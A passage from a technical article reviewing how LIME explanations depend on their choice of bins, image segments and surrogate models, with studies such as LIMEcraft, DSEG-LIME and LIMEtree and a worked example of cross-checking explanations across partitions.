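These figures are for the quartile cells before LIME merges them into on/off vectors. The trees had a larger advantage over the merged version, which LIME uses, matching its uniformity with only a fraction as many cells.

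The comparison is less impressive given how small the datasets are. The diabetes data have 442 rows, so with 428 occupied cells nearly every row had its own cell, and a cell with one row is always perfectly uniform. The tree's 224 cells held about two rows each, so it was also close to memorising the data. The housing result is stronger because 80 cells for 506 rows is about six rows per cell.

A tree should do well on this test anyway, because it is built to make cells uniform and Sokol and Flach scored it on the same rows it was fitted to.

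Sokol and Flach also used the true labels in place of a black box's predictions, and argue that this doesn't affect the experiment's validity. The experiment does support the general point that boundaries chosen using the target follow it more efficiently than quartiles do. But true labels contain noise that a good model wouldn't reproduce, so the exact numbers may not carry over to real explanations. The experiment also didn't test whether better cells led to better coefficients.

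LIME's public code offers a partial version of this remedy. Its "entropy" setting can use labels to place bin boundaries, and a user could supply the black box's predictions as those labels. This setting still bins each column separately, whereas a tree can split older applicants by income without splitting younger ones. Using a tree's cells directly would require a different surrogate, since LIME's has one on/off entry per column.

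Learned bins also make models harder to compare. If two models produce different age ranges, a user can't directly compare their coefficients for age.

### Explaining a table without bins

Bins are optional for tables, because columns such as age and income are already understandable. LIME's code lets the user turn binning off, in which case it draws values for each numerical column from a normal distribution, centred on the column's mean or, if the user chooses, on the value in the case being explained. It rescales the columns by their standard deviations and fits the surrogate to the resulting numbers. Each numerical column's coefficient then describes how the output changes as that column increases.

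This is more accurate for the threshold example. With equal weights and evenly spread values, a straight line fitted to the black box has a slope of about 1.4, so an increase of 0.1 in $x$ adds about 0.14 to the output. The line is broadly right at both $x = 0.60$ and $x = 0.65$, since higher values favour class 1. The binned explanation wrongly presented the range containing 0.60 as evidence for class 1.

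However, a slope can miss effects that rise and fall. Suppose a black box returns 1 for the lowest and highest quarters of $x$ and 0 in between, as a health model might for blood pressure. By symmetry, the fitted slope is 0. Quartile bins give a case at $x = 0.1$ a coefficient of $1 - 0.33 = +0.67$, which correctly shows that its range matters. Sampling closer to the case wouldn't help the slope, because the output is flat around 0.1. Using a slope also means the user has to interpret a change per standard deviation instead of reading a range.

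Sokol and colleagues add that turning off binning makes LIME less local, because the surrogate no longer has an input showing whether a sample stayed in the case's range. The explanation then relies on the sampling and the proximity weights to stay local, but even samples centred on the case are spread as widely as the whole dataset. They point out that Laugel and colleagues turned binning off when comparing LIME with sampling at the boundary, so those scores don't describe tabular LIME as most people run it.

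Gruber found that binning gave less stable coefficients than the other ways of drawing numbers in the R version of LIME, at every sample size tested. Gruber explained ten rows of the Boston housing data ten times each and measured how much the coefficients varied. The comparison may not be entirely fair, because a coefficient for a range and a coefficient for a slope may be on different scales.

Sokol and colleagues also describe a compromise that keeps the readable ranges. LIME could first draw complete rows near the case, then record which bins their values fall in. This avoids turning ones and zeros back into numbers, and a sampler that takes points between pairs of real rows could preserve some of the correlation between columns. But the samples must be close enough to the case to describe its surroundings and far enough away to include different predictions. If the black box gives the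 same output for all of them, every coefficient will be zero.

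## How can components be chosen better, and the explanation checked?

LIME's default components come from an algorithm that has no information about the black box or the person asking for the explanation. A user can instead draw the components, take them from a neural network that finds objects, or use units already used in the field, such as the text blocks on a form. These choices often make explanations easier to read, but it is harder to show that the explanations describe the black box more accurately, because most of the usual checks reuse the components they are meant to test.

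### Regions drawn by the user

With *LIMEcraft*, the user outlines a region of the image or uploads a file of outlines. The software then divides the inside and the outside separately, so no component crosses the outline. It does this with K-means, an algorithm that sorts pixels into a chosen number of similar groups. It also suggests how many components to put on each side to keep their sizes about equal. If a skin lesion fills a fifth of the picture and the user wants 50 components, it suggests 10 inside the lesion and 40 outside. The user can ask for more inside to get finer detail. The remaining steps are the same as in LIME.

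In one skin photograph, the default segmentation divided the lesion into only two superpixels but cut the rest of the picture much more finely. Drawing the outline by hand solves this problem. It also helps when one object partly hides another, or when stripes and noise cause the algorithm to segment the image badly.

The software also lets the user recolour, enlarge, move, rotate or remove the outlined region and compare the predictions. These edits test properties that switching components on and off can't express. In one example, a classifier with 64.6% accuracy over seven classes gave a 55% probability that a lesion was an ordinary mole. Recolouring the lesion changed the prediction to a benign keratosis at 99.8%, and enlarging it changed the prediction to melanoma, a skin cancer, at 53%. Removing the hair from the picture, which *LIMEcraft* counts as a minor change, lowered the probability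 of a mole to 34% and made melanoma the most likely class. Some of this effect may come from the algorithm that filled in the skin where the hair had been.

There is little evidence for the drawn components themselves. In one test, the developers added increasing noise to ten images of handwritten digits and measured how much the explanations changed. With strong noise, explanations based on a hand-drawn outline changed less than LIME's. But the outline stayed the same while the noise changed LIME's automatic segments, so some of this stability came from the test's design. The noise also showed how much LIME's explanations depended on the segment boundaries. Fixing one boundary hides this dependence without showing that the boundary is a good one.

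Twenty people also tried both tools on five photographs and rated *LIMEcraft* higher on every question. They most valued choosing their own superpixels. They disagreed about whether editing the image helped them find a model's weaknesses and whether they would use the tool again.

### Segments from a large segmentation model

Drawing outlines by hand takes too long for hundreds of images. *Beyond Pixels* (Knab, Marton and Bartelt, 2024) proposes DSEG-LIME, which gets its components from a segmentation model trained on a very large collection of images. The paper mainly uses SAM (Segment Anything), which can outline a whole car as well as its doors and windscreen.

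DSEG-LIME first runs SAM on the whole picture and discards segments smaller than 500 pixels. The remaining segments may overlap, so it arranges them in a tree. For two segments $s_1$ and $s_2$, it calculates

$$\text{overlap}(s_1, s_2) = \frac{|s_1 \cap s_2|}{|s_2|}$$

which is the share of $s_2$ that lies inside $s_1$. If a door covers 2,000 pixels and 1,900 of them lie inside the car's segment, the overlap is 0.95, and the door becomes a part of the car. LIME then explains the prediction with the largest segments, after DSEG-LIME has attached any leftover pixels to the nearest one. If the user wants more detail, DSEG-LIME splits the most important segments into their parts and runs LIME again.

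Knab and colleagues tested the version without this second stage on 100 ImageNet photographs, using a network called EfficientNetB4. They adjusted four older segmentation methods to produce about as many segments as SAM, which averaged 21 per photograph. Each explanation showed at most three segments. These are the results with LIME's ordinary sampling and fitting:

| Segmentation | Prediction changed without the explanation's segments | Prediction survived with only those segments | Incremental deletion (lower is better) | Mean rating by users, out of 5 |
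|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM | 72 of 100 | 77 of 100 | 1.12 | 4.16 |
| SLIC | 39 | 74 | 0.81 | 3.01 |
| Quick shift | 33 | 68 | 1.57 | 1.99 |
| Felzenszwalb | 43 | 71 | 1.49 | 3.25 |
| Watershed | 44 | 79 | 0.79 | 2.59 |

Incremental deletion removes segments one by one, starting with the most important, and adds up the network's confidence until the predicted class changes. SAM's score of 1.12 looks odd, because the same segments scored between 0.44 and 0.50 with three other versions of LIME (S-LIME, GLIME and BayLIME). Each of the other segmentation methods scored almost the same with all four versions.

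SAM's clearest advantage is in the first column of results. Changing the version of LIME changed that score by at most two images for any segmentation method, while replacing SAM with another method lowered it by at least 28. The choice of components therefore affected this score far more than the improvements in sampling and fitting did.

However, the test suits SAM. ImageNet's classes are mostly objects, and SAM often puts a whole object in one segment, so three segments can easily cover it. SAM's explanations also covered slightly more of the picture, averaging 17% compared with 12% to 15% for the others. The extra coverage can't explain the whole difference, because SLIC's explanations covered 15% and changed the prediction on only 39 photographs.

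The same design could hide a small shortcut. A 20 × 20 pixel watermark has 400 pixels, so DSEG-LIME would discard its segment and leave the mark inside a larger one. The second stage wouldn't recover it because the segment is gone. The second stage can also miss larger parts whose effects cancel, as can refining sentences into words.

For the ratings, 87 people recruited online judged explanations of 20 photographs. They chose SAM's explanation as the best in 1,042 of 1,740 comparisons, or 60%. But they rated how well the explanations matched their intuition and the predicted class, and could not know what the network had used. Knab and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation people find intuitive may not reflect how a model works.

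They also warn that DSEG-LIME may do worse than the older methods when finding meaningful parts takes specialist knowledge. In those cases, the field may already have suitable units. For example, the text blocks that Telnoff and colleagues used on scanned pages exposed identification codes that superpixels had mostly missed. Doctors have standard ranges for blood pressure, and lenders have income bands. Using these units requires no drawing and no guess about a particular model, but they reflect how people in the field divide the data, and a model trained on that data may divide it differently.

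### What can a different surrogate repair?

A more flexible surrogate can describe the effects of combinations of components, which a linear one averages out. *LIMEtree* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) uses a regression tree, which makes its prediction by checking whether particular components are on or off, one after another. For the text "not good", a tree that splits on "not" and then on "good" has four leaves, so it can store the classifier's four outputs exactly. One tree can also cover several classes, so a user can ask what would change the prediction from one breed of dog to another.

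In a test on 100 ImageNet photographs, with black as the replacement value, trees approximated the network more closely than a linear surrogate that kept every component. For the network's top class, the weighted mean squared error was 0.0343 for the linear surrogate and 0.0069 for the tree. Taking square roots gives typical errors of about 0.19 and 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. On average, the trees were a little over half as deep as they would need to be to split on every component.

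A tree that splits on every component has no error, because each on/off vector gets its own leaf. This takes $2^d$ queries for $d$ components, which is 1,024 for ten components and about two million for the 21 segments of an average photograph in DSEG-LIME's tests. Sokol and Flach also offer a guarantee that takes less computation. For each leaf of a smaller tree, they find the sample with the fewest components off and store the black box's output for it. The tree is then exactly right for that sample in each leaf but less accurate for the others, and the error for the top class rises to 0.0144.

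The extra detail can be hard to use. In a pilot study with eight people, participants answered 25% more questions correctly with the tree than with LIME, but all of them found the tree difficult or very difficult. They all found LIME easy, which Sokol and Flach interpret as overconfidence. Sokol and Flach have in mind a tool that would let users query the tree instead of reading it themselves.

*Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (March 2026) tries to improve tabular explanations in a similar way. It fits an ordinary decision tree to the neighbourhood samples, then converts the tree into a small neural network. An ordinary tree jumps from one answer to another at each boundary, but the network replaces the jump with a smooth curve and adjusts all the boundaries together. The study used three surrogates to explain a neural network on eight datasets and measured $R^2$ on altered rows.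 Four of them show the range of results:

| Dataset | Linear surrogate | Decision tree | Neural decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| California housing | 0.30 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| Diabetes | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.92 |
| Ames housing | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.71 |

The neural decision tree had the highest $R^2$ on every dataset except Ames housing, where the linear surrogate did best, out of eight in total. The neural tree's explanations were usually a little less repeatable. The difference was largest on the handwritten digits, where the similarity between runs was 0.82, compared with 0.98 for the linear surrogate. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* suggests that this variation could help by giving more chances to find a faithful explanation. That seems optimistic, since a user with two conflicting explanations needs a way to tell which is better.

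The following equation shows how much a new surrogate can repair. Let $\bar f(z')$ be the black box's average output over all the altered inputs that share the on/off vector $z'$. With equal weights, the surrogate's mean squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(z) - g(z'))^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(\bar f(z') - g(z'))^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\text{Var}(f(z) \mid z')\big]$$

A better surrogate can reduce only the first term on the right. The second is the variation in the model's output among inputs with the same on/off entries. It is zero for images with a fixed replacement colour, but usually not for binned tables. In the earlier example with a threshold inside a bin, a linear surrogate makes the first term zero, but its $R^2$ is still 0.02. No tree or neural network could do better with the same on/off entry. A surrogate that takes the original numbers as inputs instead of the bins could.

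Component bias can remain even when both terms are zero. If one segment contains a dog's head and collar, a tree can split only on whether the whole segment is on. A tree also reproduces any strange effects of the replacement value. In one photograph of a dog with a tennis ball, blacking out three segments made the network's top prediction "volcano", with 17% probability. A perfect tree would include this result, although it is little help in understanding how the network recognises dogs or tennis balls.

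### Who should choose the components?

The main objection to components that people find meaningful is that the model may not use them. A network might recognise a bird from the texture of its feathers and the branch beside it, while the user's components are "wing", "beak" and "background". A related problem, which *LIMEcraft* acknowledges, is that people drawing regions by hand won't mark something they don't expect to matter, or a lesion they haven't noticed.

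The unmarked part of the picture still gets components, so an unexpected feature there can still show up in the explanation. The more serious danger is an outline that includes more than its label suggests. For example, a photograph might show a lesion with a doctor's pen mark beside it, where the lesion adds 0.20 to a cancer score and the pen mark adds 0.40. If the user's outline includes both, the region labelled "lesion" gets a coefficient of 0.60, and the user concludes that the model relies on the lesion. If the outline leaves out the pen mark, the lesion gets 0.20, and the larger coefficient outside the outline gives the user a reason to look there.

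Sokol and Flach argue that the components determine which question the explanation answers, so people with different questions need different components. A doctor may want to know whether a classifier uses the lesion at all, while an engineer may want to know which edge of the lesion matters. Ribeiro and colleagues also noted in 2016 that what counts as interpretable depends on the audience. No automatic segmentation can determine which components are needed, because people can ask both questions about the same picture.

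Sokol and Flach therefore encourage users to merge segments into concepts that mean something to them. The segments don't have to touch, so scattered patches of background can form a single component. Merging also leaves fewer components, which makes a complete tree feasible. They report that drawn or object-based segments appear to give better results than segments that follow edges, but are harder to automate.

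Both sides have a point, but about different tasks. If someone already suspects that a classifier relies on a particular object, drawing a component around that object is the most direct way to find out, provided the outline is accurate. But if someone is searching for a problem that nobody has thought of, the search depends on what the user thinks to draw. A plain grid or an automatic segmentation would then be a useful second check, even if it is harder to read.

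The model can also guide the choice of components. *LIMEcraft* suggests turning a heatmap, calculated from a network's internal gradients, into outlines for the components. This could find regions that the user would have ignored, but it requires access to the model's internals, and any error in the heatmap would affect the components. For tables, decision-tree bins serve a similar purpose and need only the black box's outputs.

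### Surrogate fit

Local fidelity takes the least extra computation to check, because LIME has already collected the data for it. Ribeiro and colleagues propose estimating the surrogate's faithfulness on the neighbourhood samples, showing the result to the user, and using it to choose between kinds of surrogate. A low $R^2$ can be a sign that a linear surrogate is averaging over strong interactions, or that most of the variation in the output occurs within bins. Measuring $R^2$ on new samples also helps detect overfitting, which is more likely with a flexible surrogate.

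A high $R^2$ is much less informative, because it measures the surrogate's fit only on the altered inputs that this partition allows. Testing the surrogate on new samples from the same partition has the same limitation.

Choosing the partition with the highest $R^2$ is also risky. Each partition creates a different set of altered inputs, and the black box's output may vary more on one set than another. A coarse partition can score well because it never produces the inputs that would be hard to predict. For example, merging $b$ and $c$ in the earlier three-part model gave a perfect fit but hid which of the two mattered.

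### Agreement between runs

Agreement between runs measures only sampling noise, since every run uses the same components and replacement values. In tests of DSEG-LIME, Knab and colleagues explained each photograph 16 times and averaged the standard deviations of the coefficients. With ordinary LIME, the result was between 0.010 and 0.012 for all five segmentation methods, so repeatability barely distinguished them. Yet removing the highlighted segments changed the prediction on 72 photographs with SAM and only 33 with quick shift.

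Changing the segmentation algorithm's random seed between runs makes the check more demanding. Adding a little noise to the picture can have the same effect, because it moves the segment boundaries. If the explanation changes a lot, it may depend on where the boundaries fall. Noise can also change the black box's behaviour, so it is best to confirm that the prediction stays about the same.

### Insertion and deletion tests

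Insertion and deletion scores don't use the surrogate's predictions, so they can detect a bad ranking that $R^2$ misses, as they did for the document partition with the highest $R^2$.

But the tests usually remove the same components that LIME used, so the segment that contains a dog's head and collar would pass. Removing it lowers the score by 0.02, exactly as its coefficient predicts, but the test never removes the collar alone.

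A similar problem arises when the explanation and the test use the same replacement value. Knab and colleagues recognise that filling segments with a fixed value can bias their tests, and suggest generating replacement content instead. Generated content has its own biases, but using it to test an explanation made with black patches would at least keep the explanation and the test from sharing the same bias.

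Removing the top three components may erase half of the picture under one partition and a tenth under another. A fairer comparison of the two partitions would remove equal areas from both and include a random ranking of each partition's components as a baseline.

Knab and colleagues also randomised the network's weights to see whether the explanations changed. An explanation that stays the same with random weights probably reflects the picture and its segments more than the model. This check can expose a badly broken method, but an explanation can depend on the model's weights and still have component bias.

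### Models whose reasons are known

The most convincing check is to explain a model whose important features are already known. Ribeiro and colleagues did this in a 2016 test, and LIME recovered more than 90% of the important words. LIME drew 15,000 samples for each review, three times the current default for text, and listed ten words. But its components matched the models' single-word features, so the test did not require LIME to separate two features that shared a component or to recognise one feature split across several.

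Recall was also a fairly lenient measure. It counts how many of the right words appear in the explanation, but doesn't penalise extra words or check the size and sign of the coefficients. If a model used four words in a review, an explanation that listed those four and six irrelevant ones would have perfect recall.

Larger components would make the problem worse. Suppose ten important words each appear in a different 15-word sentence. An explanation made up of those ten sentences would include every important word, but 140 of its 150 words would be irrelevant.

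Another experiment in the 2016 paper doesn't avoid the matching problem, even though it included the random forest trained on averaged word embeddings, which had no feature for any single word. Ribeiro and colleagues marked a quarter of the words as untrustworthy and called a prediction untrustworthy if deleting those words changed it. The correct answers therefore came from deleting words, which is also how LIME makes its samples. LIME identified untrustworthy predictions better than the other methods for every model and both datasets. This shows that LIME can predict the effects of deleting words, but it doesn't test whether deleting words is a good way to study the forest.

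A harder test would train a model to rely on something that doesn't match the components, such as a small watermark, and count how often each partition reveals it. The tester would need to confirm that the model uses the watermark, perhaps by adding it to new pictures. A partition that passes could still miss other kinds of shortcut, and a model with a planted shortcut may behave differently from an ordinary one. Still, bad components can make this test fail, which was almost impossible in the 2016 recall test.

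### Repeating the explanation with other components

Sokol and Flach call for testing an explainer's individual parts as well as the finished explanation. One way to test the components is to change them and see which conclusions stay the same. The following procedure combines the methods above, but none of those works tests it as a whole.

1. Explain the prediction with at least three partitions. One can follow objects or other familiar concepts, but at least one should ignore the user's expectations.
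2. Use at least two replacement values with each partition. Leave out any that barely change a component, such as off-white for snow.
3. Repeat each explanation with new samples, and increase their number until the sampling noise is small compared with the differences of interest.
4. Name a few regions of the picture. Spread each coefficient evenly over its component's pixels, and add up the pixels in each region.
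5. Report the regions that keep the same sign and a similar size throughout. For anything that appears under only some of the settings, alter that part alone and query the black box again.

The fourth step puts the coefficients on a roughly common scale. The scale is only approximate because a component's effect may come from a few of its pixels, and because interactions can change the total when a region is split into many components.

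Sokol and Flach give a real example of the second step, using a photograph of a husky divided into 11 segments. When they replaced segments with mean colours, two neighbouring segments had the largest coefficients, 0.41 and 0.33. When they used black instead, the first fell to 0.30 and the second stayed at 0.33. They used the same on/off vectors both times, so sampling noise didn't cause the difference. The results support the claim that both segments matter, but not that the first matters more.

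An invented example shows all the steps together. A classifier gives a photograph of a dog on snow a "wolf" score of

$$f = 0.30 + 0.30\,(\text{share of snow visible}) + 0.20\,(\text{face and ears both visible}) - 0.10\,(\text{collar visible})$$

The original photograph scores 0.70. Snow covers 50% of the picture, trees 30%, the face 10%, and the ears and collar 5% each. The replacements are a grass texture, which has no effect of its own, and black, which also lowers the score by 0.10 times the share of the picture it covers.

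The first partition has five components: the face, ears, collar, snow and trees. The second merges the three parts of the dog. The third joins the face to the collar and the ears to the trees, and cuts the snow in half. With equal weights and no sampling noise, the totals for each region are:

| Partition | Replacement | Snow | Dog | Trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five parts | Grass | +0.30 | +0.10 | 0 |
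| Five parts | Black | +0.35 | +0.12 | +0.03 |
| Whole dog | Grass | +0.30 | +0.10 | 0 |
| Whole dog | Black | +0.35 | +0.12 | +0.03 |
| Mixed parts | Grass | +0.30 | +0.01 | +0.09 |
| Mixed parts | Black | +0.35 | +0.03 | +0.12 |

In the third partition, the component that joins the ears to the trees gets +0.10 with grass. The ears account for all of it, but trees make up six sevenths of the component's area, so the trees get most of the credit.

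The user can report that snow raises the "wolf" score by about 0.30 to 0.35. The dog's effect is positive in every row but varies too much to report a size, and the trees' effect disappears under two settings. Covering only the trees with grass leaves the score at 0.70, which confirms that the classifier does not use them.

The collar needs the same kind of follow-up, because its negative effect appears only in the five-part explanation and is hidden in the totals for the whole dog. It would be a mistake to discard the effect for that reason, as it would have been to discard the identification codes that stood out mainly when the components were text boxes. Covering only the collar with grass raises the score from 0.70 to 0.80, so the user can report that effect as well.
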